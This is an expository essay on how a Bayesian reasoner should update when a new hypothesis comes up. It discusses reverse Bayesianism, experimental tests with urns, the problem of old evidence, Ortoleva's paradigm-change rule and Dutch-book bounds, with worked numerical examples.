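Lehman and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that carries more fuel than it needs to reach its destination. Suppose the extra fuel costs £500 per flight and losing the aircraft would cost £500 million. The fuel is worth carrying if it has more than one chance in a million of saving the aircraft. The airline only has to judge whether emergencies in which more fuel would help happen on more than one in a million flights, and it doesn't have to know what the emergency would be.

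Waiting can be valuable for the same reason. Suppose a company can build a factory for £100 million. According to its model of the market, the factory will certainly bring in £150 million. If the company has missed something important, the factory will bring in nothing. Waiting a year would cost £5 million but would show whether it has missed something. The table gives the profit or loss in millions of pounds.

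| Rule | Choice | If the model is right | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with no catch-all | Build now | +50 | −100 |
| Multiplier rule with any λ | Build now | +50 | −100 |
| Expected utility with 20% on the catch-all | Wait | +45 | −5 |
| Worst case of the two | Never build | 0 | 0 |

The multiplier rule doesn't help here, because it ignores anything with zero probability under the model. Worst-case reasoning avoids every loss, but it gives up £50 million if the model is right. The Bayesian with a catch-all gives up only £5 million. She doesn't need a precise probability for the catch-all either, because waiting is better than building now as long as that probability is above 5%.

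An infra-Bayesian would also wait if she gave 20% of her prior to the partial hypothesis that the factory may fail but that a year's delay will reveal it. If she gave that 20% to "anything may happen", she would have to allow for a misleading year followed by a failed factory, which would lose £105 million, and building now would look better than waiting. The Bayesian's advantage in the table therefore comes mostly from her assumption that the catch-all's effects would show up in time. If they wouldn't, the £5 million she paid to wait is wasted.

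Searching for new hypotheses is harder to plan than waiting. Feduzi and Runde point out that Bayesian decision theory gives little guidance on how to draw up a list of possibilities, since it starts from an existing list. People tend to stop adding to the list too early, and simple remedies include using a checklist or asking why the opposite might be true. Feduzi and Runde propose a more systematic method, adapted from Francis Bacon's work of 1620, in which inventing rival hypotheses is part of testing the current ones.

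Rivalry between people can also help uncover a missing hypothesis. As Fuchs and Hartmann note, a defence lawyer can attack the evidence or offer another explanation of it, and has an incentive to think of one that the police have missed. Such challenges make trials slower and more expensive even when the police were right.

Some decisions have to be made before the search is finished. A patient with a dangerous fever may die before the doctor has identified the cause. If the doctor suspects a bacterial infection but doesn't know which bacterium is responsible, she can give an antibiotic that works against many kinds, including some she hasn't thought of. If her best guess about the bacterium was right, a more specific drug would have worked as well, with less risk of side effects or of encouraging resistance.

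## How should beliefs change when a new hypothesis arrives?

Suppose the doctor reads about a disease that is new to her and would explain her patient's fever. Bayes' rule only updates credences she already has, so she can't use it to add the disease to her list. Her credences in the old causes already add up to one, so some of them must fall to make room. She has to decide how much credence to give the new disease and which of the old causes to take it from.

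### Keeping the old ratios

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013) that the old hypotheses should all lose credence in proportion. If two hypotheses have credences of 0.6 and 0.4, and a newcomer gets 0.2, they fall to 0.48 and 0.32. In symbols, if s and s′ are possibilities that the reasoner already knew about, and π₀ and π₁ are her credences before and after the discovery, then

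π₁(s) / π₁(s′) = π₀(s) / π₀(s′)

The name comes from a comparison with ordinary learning, in which evidence rules out possibilities and the credences in the rest grow in proportion. When a new possibility is added, the credences in the existing ones shrink in proportion. If she later ruled out the new possibility, Bayes' rule would return her credences in the original two to 0.6 and 0.4.

In this theory, a state of the world specifies what each available action would lead to. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, illustrate this with a student choosing between two graduate schools, each of which she thinks could lead to a job at a research university or a teaching college. That makes four states. When she realises that she might end up in the private sector, there are nine, and the ratios among the probabilities of the original four stay the same. Karni and Vierø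 derive this from assumptions about her preferences. The main one, which anyone who doubts the conclusion will probably doubt too, is that the discovery doesn't change her attitude to risk or her choices among bets that concern only the old states.

The rule doesn't determine how much credence the new hypothesis should get. It also allows the student's credence in further surprises to fall or rise. It may fall because she thinks there are now fewer kinds of job left to discover, or rise because she thinks she knows less about careers than she had assumed.

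The rule is most convincing when a discovery adds new possibilities and leaves the old ones intact. Suppose an urn contains 50 black and 50 white marbles, and someone pours in an unknown number of red ones. Drawing black must still be as likely as drawing white, however many red marbles there are. Sometimes, though, a discovery also shows that an old possibility was never real. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the theory to allow for this.

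### A surprise party

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that a new hypothesis should sometimes change the relative probabilities of the old ones. In one example, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him. The suggestion should make him less confident that they are having an affair, but it gives him no reason to lower his probability that they are just friends, so the ratio between the two probabilities should change.

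In the table's example, before he thinks of the party, he considers a secret visit very unlikely if they are just friends. Afterwards he thinks that just friends would have a 10% chance of planning a party, which would lead to such a visit half the time. Without a party, the chance of a visit is 0.005, so the probability of a visit if they are just friends is now 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0545.

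| | Affair | Just friends |
|---|---|---|
| Credence before the visit | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Probability of the visit, with no thought of a party | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Credence after the visit | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Probability of the visit, allowing for a party | 0.5 | 0.0545 |
| Credence once he has thought of the party | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The odds change from about 5 to 1 for an affair to 2 to 1 against. The party is one thing friends might be doing, so thinking of it makes the visit more probable if they are just friends.

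A defender of Karni and Vierø could reply that the man's old hypothesis was really "just friends, with no party". The odds between that hypothesis and an affair hardly change. But Mahtani (2021) describes a case in which it isn't clear which ratios to keep. A guest is staying in a flat where she thinks only Bob and his landlord live. She hears singing in the shower and has a credence of 0.5 that it is Bob and 0.5 that it is the landlord. Because Bob is the only tenant she knows of, her credence that a tenant is singing is also 0.5. Then it occurs to her that there might be another tenant, and she gives a credence of 0.2 to that person being the singer.

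If she keeps the ratio between Bob and the landlord, each gets 0.4. The chance that a tenant is singing is then 0.6, which changes the ratio between "a tenant" and "the landlord". If she keeps the second ratio instead, the landlord stays at 0.5 and Bob drops to 0.3. She can't keep both ratios, because "Bob" and "a tenant" meant the same thing to her before and no longer do.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds by dividing the change into two stages. The guest first works out how her old possibilities correspond to the new ones, and only then assigns credences. A rule about ratios applies at the second stage and can't replace the first. Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, concludes that rationality constrains a person's response to new possibilities much less than her response to new evidence.

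The reasoner can keep the old ratios if each hypothesis gives a fixed probability to everything she might observe. The probability of 55 heads under a bias of 0.75 is the same whether or not she has thought of a fair coin. "Just friends" doesn't fix the probability of a secret visit, so its likelihood depends on how many explanations the man has considered. Most everyday hypotheses, and many scientific ones, are like "just friends" in this respect.

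### What people do when an urn changes

Becker and colleagues tested whether people keep the old ratios. In their first experiment, 344 students in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched 20 draws, with replacement, from an urn of 60 balls. The urn held 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190, but the students didn't know these proportions. Each token was worth five cents. The students estimated the probability of each prize and named the lowest price at which they would sell a draw. Their two probabilities didn't have to add up to one, so a total below one showed that they thought some other prize was possible.

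The experimenters then revealed a hidden urn and poured its 15 balls into the original one. Each new ball was worth 15 tokens for some students and 375 for others. This lowered the true proportions of the old prizes from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.32 and 0.48. Some students had heard beforehand that the urn contained "two and only two prizes", while others had heard that new balls might be added. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2023) later presented the results, comparing each student's ratio between the two old prizes before and after the surprise.

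| Warning | New prize | Average change in ratio | Same ratio | Moved one way | Moved the other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 15 | 0.007 | 23 | 29 | 23 |
| No | 375 | 0.039 | 12 | 31 | 32 |
| Yes | 15 | 0.016 | 23 | 33 | 37 |
| Yes | 375 | 0.007 | 10 | 29 | 61 |

The average changes were small compared with the true ratio of 0.67. Students did revise the estimates themselves, by about 0.10 for the smaller old prize and 0.12 for the larger one, when the correct changes were 0.08 and 0.12. The last row was the only one in which significantly more students moved one way than the other. Students followed the rule on average, but most followed it only roughly, since just 68 of the 343 in the table kept exactly the same ratio.

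Before the surprise, 327 of the 344 students left no probability for an unknown prize. That includes 182 of the 193 who had heard that new balls might be added. Afterwards, 44 students left some room for yet another prize, compared with 10 before. The warning did affect prices. Students who received it asked for about 25 tokens more for a draw from the original urn, which suggests hope rather than fear of the unknown. (Becker and colleagues caution that asking for selling prices tends to make uncertain prospects look more attractive.)

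In the second experiment, 174 students at Warwick Business School each made 30 draws from four virtual urns of 100 marbles, without being told which colours to expect. The urns held between two and four colours, and in some urns the rarest colour made up 12% of the marbles. After every draw, the students estimated the probability of each colour they had seen and of "any other".

The ratio between the old colours again did not change systematically when a new one appeared. In 193 of the 427 cases where a student met a third colour, the ratio stayed exactly the same. In 116 of those 193, the student didn't change the old estimates at all, and so took the new colour's whole share from "any other". But the new colour and the remaining "any other" together got significantly more than "any other" had before. Some increase is reasonable, because drawing a new colour is evidence that other colours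 are common. Becker and colleagues attribute the result to the bias that support theory describes, in which listing possibilities separately leads people to give them more probability. About a third of the students still expected another colour after 30 draws.

Both experiments either kept the contents of the old urn inside the new one or left the urn unchanged and revealed more of it. They show that people can apply the rule where it is clearly right, but they don't test cases like the surprise party. The published version, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), adds a situation in which the whole regime might change. In that situation, people eventually replaced their model of the old world with a completely different one.

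That can be good reasoning. Suppose a student thinks there is a 1% chance that the experimenter has swapped the urn for one containing only 375-token balls, and otherwise expects a fifth of the balls to be worth 375. If the next five draws are all worth 375, the odds in favour of a swap are (0.01 × 1) / (0.99 × 0.2^5), or about 32 to 1. If there was a swap, her 20 earlier draws came from a different urn and are not evidence about the current one.

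### Evidence that came before the theory

Deciding how much credence to give a new hypothesis is difficult because the reasoner usually has the evidence already. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that this is a problem for Bayesians. If the reasoner is certain of the evidence e, then P(e) = 1, and Bayes' rule gives P(h | e) = P(h) for any hypothesis h. Evidence she already knows therefore can't support a hypothesis, however well the hypothesis explains it. Yet physicists thought that the long-known anomaly in Mercury's orbit strongly supported general relativity.

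The usual solution is for the reasoner to ask what credence she would have given the hypothesis before she had the evidence, and then to apply Bayes' rule as if she were learning the evidence now. If the woman who saw twenty heads in a row before she thought of a two-headed coin decides that she would have given it a prior of one in a thousand, her credence is then 0.46. But she must not let the tosses influence the prior. If she gives the two-headed coin a prior of 0.5 because it seems plausible after so many heads, and then applies Bayes' rule to the same heads, she counts them twice and gets 0.999.

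The philosopher John Earman doubted that anyone can reliably reconstruct such a prior. As Fuchs and Hartmann report his argument, explaining the anomaly in Mercury's orbit was one of Einstein's main aims. If the orbit had matched Newton's theory, perhaps nobody would have thought of general relativity, or considered it plausible enough to work on. It may then be meaningless to ask how probable a physicist would have found the theory without the anomaly. A physicist who chooses a prior with the anomaly in mind may count it as evidence twice.

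Data can support a hypothesis that was designed to fit them. Someone who sees 700 heads in 1,000 tosses and estimates a bias of 0.7 has designed her hypothesis to fit the tosses, but they are excellent evidence that the bias is close to 0.7. Some philosophers conclude instead that such data give a theory no support, and that only new predictions count. Charles Peirce and Carl Hempel argued that infinitely many hypotheses fit any finite set of data, so fitting the data is no reason to prefer one of them. Colin Howson replied that scientists often choose a hypothesis because it fits the data, and that the data still support it.

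Tom Sterkenburg and Rianne de Heide showed that a steady supply of hypotheses tailored to past data can keep an open-minded Bayesian from reaching the truth. Suppose a coin is fair, and after 20 tosses someone proposes that the coin was bound to produce exactly the sequence seen so far and will land tails from now on. If the reasoner gives this hypothesis a prior of one in a thousand, as though it had been proposed before the first toss, the odds in its favour are about 1,000 to 1. The next head will refute it, but someone can then propose another of the same kind.

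She could avoid this by letting only later observations raise her credence in a new hypothesis, but that would be far too strict for the two-headed coin. If it started at one in a thousand after the first twenty heads, each further head would improve its odds against the weighted coin by a factor of only 1.25, so it would need 31 more heads to become equally likely. Alternatively, she could count the old tosses but give lower priors to hypotheses with longer descriptions. A hypothesis that specifies an arbitrary sequence of 20 tosses takes about 20 bits to describe, and a prior of 2^−20 would cancel the advantage it gains by fitting them.

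Fuchs and Hartmann look for a prior that doesn't depend on when a theory was invented. Their reasoner makes her credences as even as possible, given what each theory predicts. The prior of theory t is then

P(t) = exp(H(t)) / [sum over every listed t′ of exp(H(t′))]

where H(t), the *entropy* of the theory's predictions, measures how evenly it spreads its probability over the possible observations. A theory that makes precise predictions gets a low prior, and a large boost if they come true. When a new theory arrives, the reasoner recalculates all the priors and then applies all the evidence, old and new. The order in which she learned things makes no difference, so a theory gets as much credit for explaining Mercury's orbit as it would have got for predicting it.

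A bounded reasoner's ranking of theories is only sure to match an ideal reasoner's if she knows everything the theories predict. Suppose she compares two theories using one measurement, for which their predictions have entropies of 0.5 and 0.9. The first theory gets a prior of 0.40. Then she realises that they also make predictions about a second measurement, with entropies of 0.9 and 0. The second theory's prediction is very precise, so its prior falls and the first theory's rises to 0.62. Her ranking has reversed before she has made either measurement. A new theory may also make the old ratio between their priors wrong, by drawing her attention to the second measurement. Working out everything a theory predicts can take decades, as with general relativity.

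It makes sense that the order of discovery shouldn't matter, but the particular prior is harder to accept. Suppose the reasoner considers only a fair coin and a two-headed one, and plans to observe 20 tosses. The fair coin spreads its probability evenly over 2^20 sequences, while the two-headed coin predicts just one. By the formula, the prior odds are 2^20 to 1 in favour of the fair coin. Twenty heads improve the odds of the two-headed coin by the same factor, so she ends up thinking the two are equally likely. If she had planned a thousand tosses, she would also think them equally likely after a thousand heads, though most people would be sure of the two-headed coin long before then.

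### Changing models after a surprise

A reasoner who follows these methods recalculates her credences in every hypothesis. The rule in Ortoleva's *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (2010, published 2012) requires less recalculation. His reasoner gives weights to several possible priors but uses only the one with the most weight. When an event occurs, she updates that prior by Bayes' rule if it gave the event a probability above a threshold. Otherwise she multiplies each prior's weight by the probability that prior gave the event, and adopts the prior with the highest product.

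Suppose an investor has a threshold of 0.05 and two models of the stock market. The calm model has a weight of 0.9 and gives a crash this year a probability of 0.01. The turbulent model has a weight of 0.1 and gives a crash a probability of 0.3. She starts with the calm model, and then there is a crash. Because 0.01 is below her threshold, she compares 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 with 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 and adopts the turbulent model outright. A Bayesian who used both models would raise her credence in the turbulent one from 10% to 0.03 / 0.039 = 77% and keep 23% on the calm one.

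The difference affects what they do next. Suppose the chance of a second crash is 0.05 under the calm model and 0.5 under the turbulent one. The Bayesian puts the chance at 0.77 × 0.5 + 0.23 × 0.05 = 0.40. Ortoleva's investor would have said 0.05 before the first crash and now says 0.5. Ortoleva designed the rule partly to explain evidence that people overreact to dramatic and unexpected news.

A surprise makes the investor reconsider her model, but she may still keep it. If the turbulent model had started with a weight of 0.02 instead of 0.1, its product would have been 0.006 and she would have kept the calm model. Without a surprise, she can miss a better model that Laskey's searcher would adopt, because the searcher compares models after every event. If the calm model had given the crash a probability of 0.06 and the turbulent one 0.9, the turbulent model would have been more probable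 after the crash, but the crash would not have surprised the investor, so she would not have looked at that model.

Ortoleva's rule also covers events to which the current prior gave zero probability. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2021), in *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems*, describe someone who initially expects a coin to land heads or tails. She has two other priors in reserve. The first gives probability 7/8 to the coin landing on its thick edge and 1/8 to its thin edge, and the second is certain to be right only if the coin lands on one of two marked spots. The three priors have weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, respectively. If she learns only that the coin showed neither heads nor tails, she adopts the edge prior, because both reserve priors gave that event probability 1 and the edge prior has more weight.

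Now suppose she hears that the coin landed on the thin edge or a marked spot. The edge prior scores 1/3 × 1/8 = 1/24 and the marked-spot prior scores 1/6, so she adopts the marked-spot prior. But if she had first heard that the coin landed neither heads nor tails, and had then used Bayes' rule to exclude the thick edge, she would be certain of the thin edge. Her conclusion depends on whether she gets the news all at once or in parts. Dominiak and colleagues study a stricter rule that avoids this. She goes through her reserves in a fixed order and stops at the first one under which the event is possible.

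Neither rule gives the reasoner a hypothesis she didn't already have. Both describe someone who can quickly switch to another model from a stock of alternatives, but the gambler who sees a seven for the first time may have no suitable one.

### Is it irrational to break Bayes' rule?

The standard objection to such jumps is that they expose a person to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that she accepts and that together guarantee a loss. A bookmaker who knows how Ortoleva's investor will react to a crash can proceed as follows:

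1. Before any crash, he buys a ticket from her for £5. It will pay him £100 if a second crash follows the first, and the sale is cancelled if there is no first crash. She thinks this is fair, because she puts the chance of a second crash after a first at 0.05.
2. He also sells her, for 45p, a ticket that pays £45 if there is a first crash. This seems fair too, because she gives that a probability of 0.01.
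3. If the first crash happens, she adopts the turbulent model and buys back the £100 ticket for £50.

If there is no crash, she loses the 45p. If there is one, she loses £45 by selling the £100 ticket and buying it back for more, but the other ticket pays her £45, so she is again 45p worse off. A Bayesian can't lose in this way, because she puts the chance of a second crash after a first at 0.40 both before and after the first one. She would never sell the ticket for £5 and buy it back for £50.

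The loss is certain but small. Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, proves that this is true in general. Suppose someone follows Bayes' rule except for occasional changes of model, and her initial beliefs give a probability of α to ever making such a change. Then

guaranteed loss ≤ α × the largest amount she could win or lose on bets made after a change

If she sees a 5% chance of ever changing models, and never risks more than $100 afterwards, nobody can guarantee her a loss of more than $5. For the investor, the limit is 0.01 × £50 = 50p, and the bookmaker gets 45p.

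The proof uses her initial beliefs to evaluate all the bets. She accepts bets before a change of model only if she doesn't expect to lose on them. Only the later bets can have an expected loss, and they matter only if she changes models, which has probability α. A loss that is the same whatever happens can't be greater than the loss she expected at the start.

A Dutch book also needs some bets made before the change that depend on what happens after it, like the £100 ticket, and others made after the change. Weinstein shows that a reasoner who avoids the earlier kind makes the same decisions as some Bayesian with a more complicated prior. To avoid them, though, she would have to know when a change was coming, so he thinks limiting the stakes afterwards is more practical.

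The limit is useful only if α is small, and a low threshold for each event doesn't ensure this. Any particular sequence of five fair coin tosses has a probability of 1 in 32, so someone who applied Ortoleva's rule to the exact sequence with a threshold of 0.05 would reconsider her model after any five tosses. Weinstein criticises the rule for this reason. He adds that Ortoleva's axioms allow almost any threshold and almost any new beliefs after a surprise, so they barely restrict how a person changes her mind.

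She can keep α small without listing every pattern that might change her mind. Weinstein's method is to plan each change slightly in advance. Suppose she believes a coin is fair, but notices that the last twelve tosses have alternated between heads and tails. She decides to abandon her model if the next ten tosses continue the pattern, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024 if she is right about the coin. She could make about fifty such plans before their probabilities added up to 5%. The tosses that first made her suspicious don't count towards the test, so she is free to look for patterns as she goes.

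His proofs assume that she gives some probability to every possible sequence of observations from the start, so they apply to a new theory of a coin but not to the gambler who had never imagined a seven.

Weinstein compares requiring a reasoner to follow Bayes' rule perfectly to requiring a chess player to choose her whole strategy before the first move. The reasoner would have to think of every pattern that might ever convince her and give each one a prior. If she leaves one out, obeying the rule can cost her far more than a Dutch book would. For example, if she is certain that a coin is fair, she will still consider an even bet on tails acceptable after 100 heads in a row. If the coin has two heads and she bets £1 on tails on each of the next 100 tosses, she will lose £100, because updating by Bayes' rule will never make her less certain that the coin is fair.
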